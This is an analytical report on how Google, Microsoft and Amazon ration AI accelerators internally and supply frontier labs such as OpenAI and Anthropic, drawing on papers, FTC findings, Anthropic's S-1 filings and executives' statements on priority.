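Sivan and colleagues also prove several results about fairness and efficiency. They compare their market with "chip-hour" systems, which give each team a budget of time on the chips. The best known of these, Karma (Midhul Vuppalapati and colleagues, 2023), gives priority to whichever team has used the least so far.

In one example, four equally important teams share four chips for four days. The first team needs all four chips on the first day and none afterwards, while the others could use four chips every day. A chip-hour system has no information about how much the first day matters to the first team, so it gives every team one chip. The first team ends up with one chip-day when its fair share was four. In the market, each team has four credits. The first team spends all of its credits on the first day, the others save theirs for later, and every team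 gets four chip-days. Extending the example to n teams shows that no chip-hour system can guarantee a team more than 1/n of its fair share.

Chip-hour systems can also waste value. Suppose two teams both want the chips on both days, but one cares mostly about Monday and the other about Tuesday. Equal sharing leaves both worse off than if each had all the chips on the day it prefers. The market avoids this because each team can save its credits for that day. Sivan and colleagues prove that the market's allocation is Pareto efficient, meaning no other division of the same chips would make one team better off without making another worse off.

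The last theorem shows that if no team pays more than f times the average price over the whole period, every team gets at least 1/f of its fair share. For example, a team that always needs chips at busy times and pays 25 per cent above the average is still guaranteed at least 80 per cent of its fair share.

The proofs cover a single chip type and no privately owned chips. They assume that teams can predict their own needs and future prices, and that no team is large enough to move the price. That last assumption is doubtful at a company that trains frontier models, since one very large job could move the price. *Resource Allocation and Conversion along the Org Chart* (Deng, Fikioris and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to a company with several levels and to jobs that can run in any location. It proves that there is always exactly one allocation that balances the market, and uses a snapshot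 of Google's data to test a method for calculating it.

The term "fair share" is important to the question of which labs lead. In these theorems, a team's fair share is the fraction of the total weight that the company has given it. If Google's administrators gave one business unit 90 per cent of the weight, the market could still be perfectly fair in this sense. The theorems show that the system carries out the company's priorities faithfully, whether or not those priorities are wise.

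### Administrators set the weights

Prices are set automatically, but people decide how much each pool can spend. Sivan and colleagues write that the weights reflect each unit's business impact. According to Deng and colleagues, budgets reflect "long-term strategic priorities and profit potential", and a top-down planning process sets them outside the market. So units that used to argue about chips now argue partly about weights.

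Google publishes neither the weights nor the names of the units that hold them. Deng and colleagues plot teams' credits against their demand for chips in four of the markets, but they leave the numbers off the axes for confidentiality. Nobody outside the company can tell from the two papers even roughly what share of the purchasing power DeepMind has.

The credits do cost real money, because Google charges business units dollars for their market weight. The units could have spent those dollars on staff or equipment instead. If a standard unit cost $10, a price of 0.1 would mean that the least valuable job still running was worth about $1 per chip-hour to its team, which is roughly the v in the one-chip model above. Google could in principle compare that value with the rent a cloud customer would pay. The comparison would be loose, because the price depends on how much weight the administrators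 allow each unit as well as on what the chips can earn. Sivan and colleagues do not report that Google makes this comparison.

### Chips that Google can take back

A clawback means taking accelerators from one user at short notice to give them to another. Sivan and colleagues describe clawbacks in Google's training fleet as frequent and unpredictable. They say the cause could be a new AI product that suddenly needs hundreds of thousands of accelerators, an important demonstration, or a surge in demand from cloud customers. They call the marketplace a "shock absorber" for the whole company.

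Clawbacks also bring more chips into the marketplace. Teams that serve users keep spare chips in case traffic jumps. Under the old method, they couldn't safely lend these out because getting them back took too long. Now they can get them back within minutes, so Google puts many of them into the marketplace. It does the same with chips that arrive before the business unit that ordered them is due to receive them. Over one ten-week period, these two sources always added at least about 25 per cent to the marketplace's capacity, and the extra supply ran to hundreds of thousands of chips. Teams get more chips on average than they otherwise would, but they may have to give some back.

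This means Google doesn't simply put its own research first. Pichai has described forgoing cloud revenue to supply frontier research, but that concerns how Google plans to divide its chips. When those plans turn out wrong, researchers with flexible training jobs can lose chips to paying customers through clawbacks. That fits the one-chip model's prediction that exploratory work loses chips before flagship projects do. But the paper doesn't separate clawbacks for cloud customers from those for Google's own products, so clawbacks for cloud customers could happen weekly or only rarely.

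### What the market does not divide

The marketplace covers training, including experiments, but not serving finished models. It allocates several hundred thousand accelerators, a "double-digit percentage" of Google's machine-learning fleet, which could be anywhere from 10 to 99 per cent. It does not guarantee that a team will still have its chips an hour later. That would make it awkward to manage a flagship run that needs a huge block of chips for months, so Google may well supply its largest Gemini runs in some other way.

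The market divides the chips Google has already assigned to internal training, plus any on loan. It does not set the split between Google and its cloud customers. Pichai and other senior executives, who have a committee on compute, decide beforehand how much to assign to internal training.

Outside customers rent chips on demand or reserve them, rather than bidding credits. A reservation gives them exclusive use for a set period, according to Google Cloud's *About accelerator consumption options for AI/ML workloads in GKE*. A customer with a reservation therefore has more certain access than a Google researcher who gets chips through the marketplace, even if Google puts its research as a whole first when it plans.

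The weaknesses that Sivan and colleagues identify suggest that Google would need different rules to let outside labs into the same market. A pool can issue many credits, save a large number of them, and then issue far fewer. If its weight is 60 and it cuts its issue from 600 credits an hour to 60, each saved credit becomes worth ten times as much. A team can also submit a job that demands every chip of one type in one place and is set to fail immediately if it starts. The job will probably never run, so the team pays nothing, but its bid raises the price for everyone else. Google's policies forbid staff from disrupting each other on purpose, and inside one company that may be enough. Competing labs would have much more to gain from these tactics, because they benefit when a rival's computing becomes more expensive.

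### Internal rationing at Microsoft and Amazon

Microsoft and Amazon have published nothing as detailed as Google's two papers, but some of their documents cover similar ground.

*Singularity* (Shukla, Sivathanu and colleagues, 2022) describes a Microsoft system that treats accelerators worldwide as one shared pool and reserves none of them permanently. The system can pause almost any job, move it to another data centre and resume it where it stopped. It can also take chips from training jobs when users send more requests to a finished model. Jobs belong to premium, standard or basic tiers. In the paper's illustrative figures, a training job that needs 100 hours on dedicated chips would take at most about 105 hours in the premium tier and 143 in the standard tier. Basic jobs have no guaranteed completion time and lose chips first in a shortage. The tiers are closer to Meta's priority levels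 than to a market, because their prices do not change from minute to minute with demand.

*Serving Models, Fast and Slow* (Jaiswal, Jain and colleagues, 2025), a later Microsoft paper, deals more directly with the company's own products and outside users. Microsoft can rent idle copies of common AI models to outsiders as spot capacity and reclaim them in about a minute when internal demand rises. At times a quarter of the copies in a region may go to spot users. According to the paper, this typically benefits Microsoft less than running its own workloads, but more than leaving the machines idle.

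So Microsoft takes chips from its spot customers to run its own products, while Google can take chips from its flexible training jobs to serve its cloud customers. In both cases, the users who lose chips are those who accepted access without a guarantee, so the two companies' attitudes to outsiders may not differ. Neither paper shows how the companies treat a lab with a long contract.

The evidence about Amazon comes from its retail business, which is a customer of AWS. Data Center Dynamics' *Amazon's retail business resolves internal GPU capacity shortage* summarises internal documents that Business Insider obtained. Some retail employees went months without GPUs in early 2024, and later that year, in the second half, the unit was short of more than 1,000 machines with eight Nvidia H100s each, or over 8,000 GPUs. In July 2024 Amazon started Project Greenland, which pools GPUs across teams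 and ranks projects, partly by financial benefit per GPU. According to one of Amazon's guidelines, GPUs are "too valuable" to hand out first come, first served. Amazon can also take chips back from an approved project to give them to a more valuable one.

Amazon pooled its GPUs because dividing them among separate teams had left 15 to 30 per cent of the allocated capacity idle, according to a job advertisement for its Greenland team, *Senior Technical Program Manager, GenAI/ML GPU Orchestration Service, Alloy Greenland*. That is close to the 25 per cent idle in Google's static pool. Meta's advertising business had a similar problem, and *Optimizing Machine Learning Training Infrastructure* (Sullerey and Hansen, 2025) describes charging the cost of training to individual projects so that managers could favour those with the best returns.

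Amazon's case shows that a business unit can run short of chips even when its parent company owns the cloud. In December 2024, while the retail unit was still short of GPUs, Amazon announced a cluster with hundreds of thousands of Trainium2 chips for Anthropic. Retail was waiting for Nvidia machines and did not expect Trainium to help until the end of 2025, so Anthropic did not necessarily get chips that retail could have used. Retail is also not a frontier lab, and Amazon might have treated its own model developers better. A company spokesperson later told Business Insider that the estimates in the documents were out of date and that the shortage was over.

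## Contracts, filings and compelled documents: what labs have been promised

An independent lab's access to chips depends on its contracts, and none of the large supply contracts between cloud providers and frontier labs is public in full. Some of their terms are known from internal documents that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) compelled five companies to provide in 2024. More recent terms appear in securities filings, especially the prospectus that Anthropic filed in October 2026 before selling shares to the public.

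Securities filings show more about what labs owe than about what they will receive. American rules require companies to tell investors about large bills they can't avoid, but don't require cloud providers to publish when they will deliver chips to a customer or whom they will serve first in a shortage.

### The documents the FTC obtained

Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the agency order companies to answer questions and hand over documents without accusing them of anything. In January 2024 it sent such orders to Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Google's parent, Alphabet. The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) describes what staff found.

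The companies supplied information up to September 2024, so the compelled evidence is more than two years old. Staff combined or blacked out anything that might be a trade secret. They often refer to "one CSP" (cloud service provider) or "at least one partnership", so readers usually can't tell whether a remark came from Microsoft, Amazon or Google, or whether two remarks came from the same company. Staff took no position on whether anyone had broken the law.

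By then Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, Amazon $8 billion in Anthropic and Google $2.55 billion in Anthropic. The labs had agreed to spend much of this money on their investors' clouds. According to press reports that the FTC staff collected, Anthropic had promised to spend at least $4 billion with Amazon and at least $3 billion with Google, which was more than Google had invested. One provider had said publicly that separate teams negotiated its investment and its cloud contract. The internal documents suggest that several of the companies saw the two as linked. One provider's list of reasons for its partnership began with the chance to win a large cloud commitment.

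The same provider, or another, noted that the arrangement had limited downside. If the lab ran out of money, the provider could resell the computing capacity or "consume internally" what it had built. A lab therefore gains little leverage by threatening to leave, even when no other customers are waiting, because the provider's own teams can use the chips.

Some of the labs' discounts were significantly larger than those the providers advertised, which could themselves be large. Google's price list, for example, offered about 56 per cent off certain GPU machines for a three-year commitment. But the staff didn't study what other big customers had negotiated privately, so we can't tell from the documents whether the labs got better prices because their suppliers owned part of them or because they bought so much.

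The clearest case of reserved capacity is a supercomputer that Microsoft built with OpenAI for OpenAI's exclusive use. Microsoft announced the machine in 2020 and ranked it among the five largest publicly disclosed supercomputers in the world. While the exclusivity lasted, nobody else could use it at any price. Microsoft publicized this arrangement itself, so the case is weak evidence about the deals that companies preferred to keep quiet.

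The documents also show that providers had different plans for their own models. Executives at one provider agreed that it made little sense to spend twice on generative AI after investing in a lab. Another provider described such partnerships as a bridge until its own model was competitive. A lab with the second kind of partner might get generous supply for a few years and then have to compete with a stronger team inside the provider. This would resemble the "open early / closed late" pattern that Besanson and Celani describe, although nothing in the documents shows that it happened.

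Several of the partnerships contained terms on exclusivity, preference or parity, and those the FTC staff describe mostly favour the provider. At least one effectively stopped a lab from releasing a model through its own service before putting it on its partner's cloud, and a provider called simultaneous release its "core ask". The staff describe no matching promise that a lab would get new chips as early as the provider's own researchers. Such a promise may have been redacted, and it would be an obvious thing for a lab to ask for in return.

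### Supply to labs without a partner

In section 5.1.1 of their report, the FTC's staff consider whether these partnerships could leave other labs short of computing. They say a provider with a stake in one lab "might consider limiting" what it supplies to others. They also say that if a contract keeps a lab from buying elsewhere, competing clouds lose a large customer and may not grow enough to serve any customer of that size.

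The evidence behind the section is suggestive. In 2023 one provider wrote that it couldn't serve a growing number of startups, which needed GPUs in short bursts and couldn't sign long contracts. According to an internal document, a few large customers with steep discounts were using a disproportionate share of scarce GPUs, and this was "driving hoarding behavior". The FTC also highlighted that remark in its blog post on the study. One developer told reporters that it was impossible to get AI servers without an existing contract or payment in advance.

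Ordinary scarcity could also explain all of this. A provider with too few chips tends to favour customers who commit for years, whether or not it owns shares in them. The complaint about hoarding seems to come from someone who thought the large customers had too much, and the redactions hide whether those customers included the provider's own partner. The documents do support the narrower conclusion that small developers lost out because they couldn't sign the kind of contract that secures supply.

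In the *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2025), which Andrew Ferguson joined, Holyoak welcomed the FTC report's factual findings but dissented from all of Section 5, which covers access to computing and talent, the cost of switching providers, and the sensitive information providers receive. Her short statement refers to concerns in a separate statement by Ferguson and doesn't rebut the section point by point. Ferguson became the agency's chairman three days later, so Section 5, the part of the report that bears most directly on foreclosure, had little support from the FTC's new leadership.

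### How Microsoft lost its exclusive right to supply OpenAI

OpenAI made Microsoft its exclusive cloud provider in 2019, and the two companies reaffirmed this in 2023. In return, OpenAI got a dedicated supercomputer, but it couldn't rent chips elsewhere when Microsoft had too few.

In January 2025 Microsoft announced that it would replace its exclusivity on new capacity for OpenAI with a right of first refusal. OpenAI had to offer Microsoft the chance to supply any new capacity before turning to another company. Such a right protects the supplier's sales but does not oblige it to serve the customer, although OpenAI could go elsewhere if Microsoft declined.

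Microsoft gave up its right to a say over OpenAI's other suppliers in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised itself and Microsoft's stake came to about 27 per cent. In exchange, OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. The two companies revised their agreement again in April 2026. OpenAI may now offer its products on any cloud, but they still generally appear first on Azure. The announcement contained no similar promise about who gets Microsoft's chips first.

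OpenAI had meanwhile found other suppliers. In July 2025 it announced 4.5 gigawatts of data-centre capacity with Oracle, a software company that has become a large cloud provider, and press reports later put the contract at about $300 billion over five years. It also signed contracts worth up to $22.4 billion with CoreWeave, which specialises in renting out GPUs. In November 2025 it agreed to buy $38 billion of computing from Amazon over seven years. The following February Amazon said it would invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI expanded the contract by $100 billion over eight years and agreed to use about two gigawatts of Trainium capacity. Amazon thus became an investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic, so it can no longer decide which of the two to serve first simply by favouring the lab it has invested in.

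Changing suppliers also takes time, so a right to buy elsewhere is worth less to a lab that needs chips next month. OpenAI agreed to move to Azure in July 2019, and FTC staff found a change in its public code suggesting that the move was still under way 17 months later. Software for Trainium works only with Amazon's chips, so a lab that leaves Amazon for Nvidia machines also has to rewrite part of its code.

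### What Anthropic has to pay

Anthropic buys from all three large cloud providers, and its filings give the most detailed public account of a lab's supply contracts. Its *S-1*, the registration statement that contains the prospectus, appeared on 26 October 2026, and amended versions followed in November.

The amendment of 2 November lists Anthropic's minimum payments as $121.3 billion to Google by July 2033, $110.0 billion to Amazon by April 2036 and $44.9 billion to Microsoft by June 2033, according to Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. Spread evenly, these come to about $16.5 billion, $11.0 billion and $6.7 billion a year. Like other buyers of committed capacity, Anthropic must pay even if it doesn't use the chips, while its own customers can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions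 in compute*.

Zinner (2026) explains in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* that Anthropic can end these contracts only if the provider seriously breaches them and fails to fix the breach. The Microsoft contract also lets Anthropic cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft hasn't delivered. This protects Anthropic from paying for chips that never arrive, but a lab that badly needs the chips will probably wait, because other clouds are short too.

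Between May and October 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent up to $120.5 billion of Nvidia-based capacity from SpaceXAI, on terms that run into 2029. SpaceXAI is part of Elon Musk's SpaceX and competes directly with Anthropic by developing the Grok models. Either company can cancel the contracts on 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in January and March 2027. If one of them did so at the first opportunity, Anthropic would lose access to the last of the chips by about the end of June 2027. It would have paid about $22 billion by then, even at the full rate of $3.1 billion a month from December, which is less than a fifth of the $120.5 billion.

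SpaceXAI can also give notice, so this is the closest thing to a published right to take back a frontier lab's chips. SpaceXAI could reclaim the capacity to train Grok, and Anthropic would have three months to find a replacement. PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) estimated that an emergency move would cost $3 billion to $5 billion. The estimate predates Anthropic's later deals with SpaceXAI, so the cost would probably be higher now.

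Anthropic accepted such terms when its long contracts weren't covering its needs. In the third quarter of 2026 it spent $5 billion on short-term computing, which helped turn an operating profit of $974 million in the previous quarter into a loss of $567 million, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Its total computing and infrastructure bill for the quarter was $9.9 billion. Stakes, discounts and long contracts with three of the world's largest providers evidently did not get it enough chips on time, though they may have got it more than a lab without them would have got.

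### Suppliers that are also investors and competitors

Anthropic warns investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could "prioritize their own compute needs", as Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. It also warns that they may learn about its business and computing needs in ways that help them compete. The first warning suggests that Anthropic's lawyers were not confident that its contracts prevent providers from putting their own needs first. It doesn't show that any provider has done so, because companies list even unlikely risks in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

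The providers' shares give them little formal control over Anthropic. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of non-voting shares held mainly by "strategic business partners". Anthropic's agreements cap Amazon's ownership at 12 per cent and Google's at 14.99 per cent, although each can waive its cap. Amazon had invested $18 billion by late October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026).

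Some of the providers' future financing for Anthropic depends on computing capacity. Amazon has agreed to provide up to another $15 billion, in steps of $5 billion, as capacity milestones are reached. Zinner, who read Anthropic's prospectus, writes that Anthropic has to reach them. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, concludes from Amazon's quarterly report that Amazon has to meet targets for delivering computing. If the second reading is right, late delivery would delay both Anthropic's chips and its money. Google's further $20 billion depends partly on Anthropic's revenue and partly on conditions in its computing agreements with other companies.

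Anthropic is trying to depend less on its competitors. It runs its work on chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, which its prospectus describes as a "single, fungible pool" (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts*). It has also begun leasing data-centre capacity outside the big clouds through a programme called Anthropic Direct, with rent of $125.2 billion over five years. Broadcom, which helps Google make TPUs, has agreed to finance up to $42 billion of Anthropic's chip rent. Leasing TPUs this way frees Anthropic from Google's data centres, but Anthropic still needs chips that Google designed and also wants.

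### The main deals

The table covers the largest deals with the three cloud providers, plus Oracle and SpaceXAI. Several capacity figures come from announcements or press reports, and they don't all measure the same thing.

| Lab | Provider | Provider's stake | Capacity or value | Date | Published term on priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Microsoft | About 27% in October 2025 | $250bn of additional Azure services | 2019; revised 2025 and 2026 | None for chips; Microsoft's right of first refusal ended in October 2025 |
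| OpenAI | Oracle | None announced | 4.5 GW | July 2025 | None |
| OpenAI | Amazon | Up to $50bn invested | $138bn in total, including about 2 GW of Trainium | November 2025; February 2026 | None |
| Anthropic | Amazon | Capped at 12% | Up to 5 GW; at least $110.0bn | April 2026 | None; some financing depends on capacity milestones |
| Anthropic | Google | Capped at 14.99% | Reported at 5 GW; at least $121.3bn | March 2026; amended to October | None |
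| Anthropic | Microsoft | Up to $5bn invested | Up to 1 GW announced; at least $44.9bn | November 2025 | None; Anthropic can cancel undelivered blocks |
| Anthropic | SpaceXAI | None reported | Up to $120.5bn | May to October 2026 | None; either side can leave on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |

InterCapital's *Meet the Father of Claude* describes about 3.5 gigawatts of Google TPU capacity that Broadcom will supply between 2027 and 2031. This may overlap with the 5 gigawatts in press reports, so adding the two could count the same chips twice.

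### Firm commitments, options and headline totals

Two people who read Anthropic's prospectus in October reached very different totals for its computing commitments. Forlini counted $542 billion to $567 billion, while Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put them at roughly $800 billion. By 10 November the reported total was $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). This later total runs to the end of September and includes leases as well as purchases, so the increase probably doesn't mean that Anthropic bought hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of computing in two weeks.

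The three cloud minimums come to $276.2 billion, a little under a third of the November total. They are about as firm as such promises get, while the SpaceXAI contracts are much less firm. Anthropic also expects to pay $125 billion to $150 billion for more TPU capacity between 2028 and 2031, but the sum depends on prices, how much capacity arrives and whether certain conditions are met. Anthropic leaves this expected spending out of its table of obligations.

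Press figures can be too high or too low. An earlier report put Anthropic's commitment to Google at $200 billion over five years, far above the minimum in the filing, though Zinner cautions that the two figures may cover different agreements. The filing's minimum for Microsoft is 50% higher than the $30 billion of Azure spending that Anthropic and Microsoft announced in November 2025.

OpenAI hasn't published a comparable filing, so outsiders know its deals mostly from announcements, some of which described only intentions. In September 2025 OpenAI and Nvidia announced a letter of intent for at least 10 gigawatts of systems, with Nvidia investing up to $100 billion. Two months later Nvidia told its shareholders that a final agreement was not assured, so no one had promised OpenAI those chips.

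Even where both parties file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, their documents often don't match. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with the 2026 filings of its suppliers, investors and hosts. Both sides named only four of the 18 relationships, those with Amazon, Broadcom, the data-centre company Nscale and SpaceX. The cloud company Akamai disclosed a contract worth about $11.6 billion that Anthropic's prospectus doesn't name. CoreWeave announced a deal with Anthropic, reportedly worth $6.8 billion, in a press release but left it out of its securities filings.

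### From a promised gigawatt to a working one

Companies usually describe these deals in gigawatts of electrical power. One gigawatt runs 500,000 accelerators if each draws two kilowatts, including cooling and networking, or a million if each draws one. A gigawatt of older chips also does much less computing than a gigawatt of new ones, so two labs promised the same number of gigawatts may get quite different amounts of useful capacity.

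A lab can't use the capacity it has signed for until the building, power, chips and network are all ready, and much of that capacity is still far from that point. By 30 June 2026, Anthropic had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* wanted to know how much of Anthropic's capacity for 2027 and 2028 was under construction, when it would have power, and who would bear the cost if it came late.

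Late delivery reduces a lab's computing by more than the headline capacity suggests. Suppose a provider promises five gigawatts over five years and delivers one at the end of each year. By the end of the fifth year, the lab has had the first gigawatt for four years, the second for three, the third for two and the fourth for one, a total of 10 gigawatt-years. If every delivery is a year late, the total falls to six, 40 per cent less. The provider can still truthfully say that it is delivering five gigawatts.

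Such delays are common enough that providers report them themselves. CoreWeave lowered its revenue forecast in November 2025 because a data-centre developer was running late. Its customer agreed to move the delivery dates, so the contract kept its full value while the customer waited for the chips. Sean notes that in late October 2026 Microsoft told investors that some of the GPU capacity it rents from other companies would arrive later than planned. Neither company said which users would wait longest, so outsiders can't tell whether a provider spreads a delay evenly or protects its own teams from it.

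### Clauses that would show priority

Anthropic's prospectus came with 33 exhibits, which Rijo (2026) describes in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. They include a chip lease and financing agreements with Amazon, Broadcom and Google, but Rijo's list contains no hosting contract with any of the three clouds. Anthropic also redacted the price per pod of chips, the revenue targets behind Google's financing and the units of capacity behind Amazon's. The terms that would determine who gets priority are therefore either missing or redacted.

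The most useful clause would be a rule for shortages. A contract could require the provider to share any shortfall among its customers in proportion to their orders, or to supply the lab before its own teams. It could also let the provider supply itself first. If a contract for goods has no such clause, American sales law requires a seller that can't fill every order because of certain unforeseen events to divide what it has in a "fair and reasonable" way. The seller may include its own manufacturing needs in that division. A court might not apply this rule to rented computing, which is a service. Still, the rule shows the risk of leaving the matter open, since a supplier can keep a share for itself and still meet the legal standard of fairness.

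Delivery terms would show how much the provider would lose by serving someone else first. If it owes large damages for each month of delay, it has a strong reason to deliver on time. If it loses only the rent, it can give the chips to its own flagship team for six months whenever they are worth more there, as they usually are in the one-chip model.

A third kind of clause would cover what happens after delivery: whether the provider may move the lab to older chips or another site, whether it may take capacity back, and whether the lab gets the next generation of chips at the same time as the provider's own researchers. Timing could matter a great deal, because a lab that receives new chips nine months after those researchers may have all the gigawatts it was promised and still train its next model on slower machines.

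## Statements by executives and employees: who is served first

Companies have withheld or redacted the contract terms that would show who comes first in a shortage. But in 2026 executives at both Microsoft and Google publicly described an order of priority, and employees of the large providers told reporters about waiting for chips. The executives were mostly talking to investors or customers, and most of the employees who gave their names had left for startups, so each account warrants some caution.

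### Microsoft: Copilot first, Azure last

On Microsoft's earnings call of 28 January 2026, an analyst asked why the share price was falling when profits had grown by 24 per cent. He thought investors were worried that spending on data centres was growing faster than expected while Azure, the company's cloud business, was growing a little more slowly. Azure's revenue was up 39 per cent on the year before. Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, replied that investors were linking the spending too directly to Azure's growth, because a lot of the new hardware does not go to Azure.

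According to Microsoft's official transcript of the call, Hood said the company first assigns GPUs to meet growing demand for its own applications, chiefly Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant inside the Office programs, and GitHub Copilot, which helps programmers. Next come research and product development, including GPUs for the AI specialists it has hired in recent years. Azure gets the remainder. If she had given Azure all the GPUs that came online in the previous two quarters, Hood said, "the KPI would have been over 40". The KPI (key performance indicator) is Azure's growth rate.

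Azure took in more than $75 billion in the year to June 2025, or about $19 billion a quarter on average, so one percentage point of growth is worth around $190 million a quarter. Microsoft gave up at least that much, because "over 40" could mean 41 or 45. At an assumed rent of $2.50 an hour, one GPU earns about $5,500 a quarter, so $190 million is a quarter's rent on about 35,000 GPUs.

That seems low. Another analyst on the call said Microsoft had added a gigawatt of data-centre capacity in the December quarter, which could power hundreds of thousands of accelerators. Azure may have got most of the new GPUs anyway, or the true figure may have been well above 40. It is also possible that much of the new capacity was powering other machines or had only just started up. Hood's remark is good evidence that Microsoft puts some of its own work ahead of cloud sales, but it gives very little indication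 of how many chips are involved.

The order is also probably less bad for outside labs than it sounds. OpenAI and Anthropic both rent from Azure, and OpenAI alone accounts for about 45 per cent of Microsoft's $625 billion of signed but undelivered business. Later in the same call, Hood said that Microsoft's GPU contracts with some of its largest customers cover the chips' entire useful life, so those chips are already committed rather than left over after Microsoft has met its own needs. The order most likely applies at the planning stage, when Microsoft sets aside capacity for Copilot and its researchers and then decides how much to sell on long contracts. If so, it would affect a lab that already has a contract only when the lab asks for more capacity, but it would affect a customer without one immediately.

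Microsoft also reassigns chips after the planning is done, so internal teams don't necessarily keep all the chips they were given. Azure slightly beat expectations that quarter because efficiency gains had freed some capacity, which Microsoft reassigned to Azure and sold.

Satya Nadella, the chief executive, explained the order by saying that Microsoft didn't want to maximise just one of its businesses. While chips are scarce, he said, it tries to build the best portfolio by "LTV", or lifetime value, the total profit it expects from a customer over the years. In the one-chip model, he was claiming that v, the chip's value inside Microsoft, is often higher than the rent. This is plausible because Copilot customers pay for software as well as computing, but neither executive gave figures to support it.

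Hood had a reason to present Azure's slower growth as a choice, since the alternative explanation was weak demand. Nobody outside Microsoft can check what Azure would have earned with the GPUs the company used elsewhere. I would trust her more on who gets GPUs first than on how much this slowed Azure's growth, because telling Azure's customers that they get the leftover GPUs doesn't help sell Azure.

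### Microsoft's earlier shortages and OpenAI's complaints

Three years earlier, Microsoft was already putting its flagship products ahead of other internal projects and some paying customers. In March 2023, three employees told The Information that the company was limiting access to the servers that run AI models for some teams building other AI products. It wanted enough capacity for Bing's new chatbot and the AI tools it was about to announce for Office, both of which used OpenAI's GPT-4. At least one customer also described a long wait to use OpenAI's models through Azure.

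The New York Times reported in October 2024 that OpenAI employees were complaining that Microsoft did not supply enough computing power. Some said Microsoft would be to blame if a competitor built human-level AI first. OpenAI wanted more freedom to buy elsewhere at the time, and three months later Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply new capacity, so the complaints also helped OpenAI's case.

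Nadella said on the BG2 podcast in late 2025 that Microsoft had chips in stock that it couldn't plug in because it lacked buildings with power. A lab waiting for such a building would wait just as long even if it were first in the queue, so slow supply doesn't have to mean that Microsoft preferred someone else.

By September 2026 Microsoft was turning away clients because it lacked capacity, and it was losing ground to AWS, according to The Business Index's *Microsoft's Lost Clients Expose A Global AI Compute Shortage* (2026). The newsletter also reports that Microsoft plans to triple its data-centre capacity to more than 38 gigawatts by 2032. Turning away clients fits Hood's description of Azure as getting the capacity left over after other uses, but those clients could as easily be banks as AI labs.

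### Google: the frontier first

Google's executives became more explicit about their priorities during 2026. In April, Thomas Kurian, who runs Google Cloud, called the company's approach a "balanced portfolio" in Stratechery's *An Interview with Google Cloud CEO Thomas Kurian About the Agentic Moment*. On the July earnings call, Sundar Pichai said TPUs go first to developing frontier AI and then to the main products, including Search, YouTube and Cloud, according to the summary in StatementDog's *Google (GOOG) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026).

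In October he went further on the *Big Technology Podcast*. 龙 reports him as saying that having enough computing to stay at the frontier is non-negotiable and that Google plans everything else around it, which is why Cloud is forgoing some revenue. He argued that a company at the frontier sees new capabilities early and can prepare for them, and that Google uses its models to help develop the next ones, so a mediocre model would hold back its successor. As a further reason, he said that after Google gave its engineers Gemini 4 Argon, the rate at which they had to undo code changes fell by about a third.

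The change from "balanced" to "non-negotiable" may be partly due to the audience. Kurian sells computing to other AI labs and has little reason to tell them that they come second. Pichai was answering people who thought Google had quietly given up on frontier models and would do better to rent out its TPUs, so it was useful to say that DeepMind comes first. But this was awkward to tell investors in July, because it meant Google was turning down revenue just after Alphabet had reported its first negative free cash flow since 2004, as Techzine's *Google prioritizes AGI over cloud customers* points out.

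The group with first call on chips may not get the largest share of them. Kurian said in an interview with Berman (2026), *Google Cloud CEO*, that Cloud accounts for about half of Alphabet's capital. Alphabet planned to spend around $180 billion in 2026, so Cloud's half would be some $90 billion, although that also pays for buildings, ordinary servers and the chips that run Gemini for business customers. If DeepMind's frontier work needed 30 per cent of the accelerators and was served first, 70 per cent would remain for other uses.

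Berman also asked why Google doesn't keep all its chips, if the first company to build human-level AI will win. "You have to make money to fund all of this," Kurian answered. He told Stratechery that it was "overly simplistic" to think that giving chips to one group means taking them from another. Consumer chatbots are busiest during the day, so Google can rent out the same TPUs at night. Selling to outsiders also makes Google a bigger buyer, which gets it better terms from suppliers.

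Kurian is right about chips that Google hasn't bought yet, since this year's rent helps to pay for them. He is less convincing about chips already installed, because training jobs run day and night, so DeepMind and an outside lab can't take turns on the same cluster as daytime and night-time users can. Pichai's admission that Cloud is losing revenue now would make no sense without a conflict over the current chips.

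### Pichai's weekly hour and the executive committee

Pichai spends an hour a week on computing and goes into "a pretty granular level" of detail, he told Cheeky Pint in April. Google has long had budgets for computing as well as staff, but he described the current shortage as acute. An hour is too short to review many projects in detail, so he presumably settles the largest questions and leaves the rest to others.

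Speaking about investment in general, he gave no formula but said he considers, partly by intuition, what a project might be worth in five to ten years, and then checks whether the team keeps reaching its technical goals. He used this approach for Waymo and quantum computing, and he hopes AI will soon help him compare projects.

Google set up a committee of senior executives in 2025 to divide computing between Cloud, DeepMind and the consumer businesses, according to reporting by The Information cited in 董's *Agentic AI新趋势*. Kurian was probably describing the same process when he said that the executives meet regularly with Pichai to balance their priorities. Kurian's organisation supplies infrastructure to all of Alphabet, and he also runs Cloud, one of the businesses that share it. Neither source explains what happens when the executives disagree.

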